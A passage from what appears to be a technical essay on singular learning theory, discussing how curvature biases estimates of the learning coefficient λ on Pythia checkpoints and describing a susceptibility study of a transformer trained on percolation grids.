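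Even with fixed settings, differences in curvature can make the estimate rank two checkpoints in the opposite order from λ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature 10 contributes ¼ to the estimate and one with curvature 1 contributes 0.045. If one checkpoint has 1,000 directions with curvature 10 and a later one has 2,000 with curvature 1, the estimate falls from 250 to 91 while λ doubles from 500 to 1,000. Curvature varies this much in practice. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace of a typical component fell by a factor of 9.4 during training before rising again.

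An estimate can be informative even if it does not measure λ. In Ji and colleagues' earlier SGLD sweep, the chains severely degraded the model's predictions, but the estimates correlated with how well a linear readout could recover the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after the usual adjustments, stronger than for any of the local measurements. It almost disappeared for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the sweep did not show when the model learned this feature.

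None of the measurements on Pythia tests singular learning theory. A measurement is useful if it predicts something researchers can check, but to test the theory it must also show something that ordinary curvature does not predict, such as an estimate that levels off at a λ known from algebra, or directions that contribute ¼ instead of ½ or zero.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, give a good example of a measurement useful in this sense. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. To make the training grids, they occupied each site with probability h, which varied across grids, and discarded grids without a path.

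They sampled weights around each checkpoint and estimated the susceptibility, which is how the average loss would respond to a small change in h. It depends on how two quantities vary together across the samples. They focused on the sites that must be occupied to complete a path. The susceptibility from these sites was positive at every h, which they took to mean that grids with a small h make it easier to learn about paths.

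They then retrained the network on datasets weighted towards small or large h. The network learned to produce connected paths faster with small h and more slowly with large h, as predicted from the susceptibilities, which were estimated by sampling near a checkpoint. This prediction did not depend on the value of λ.
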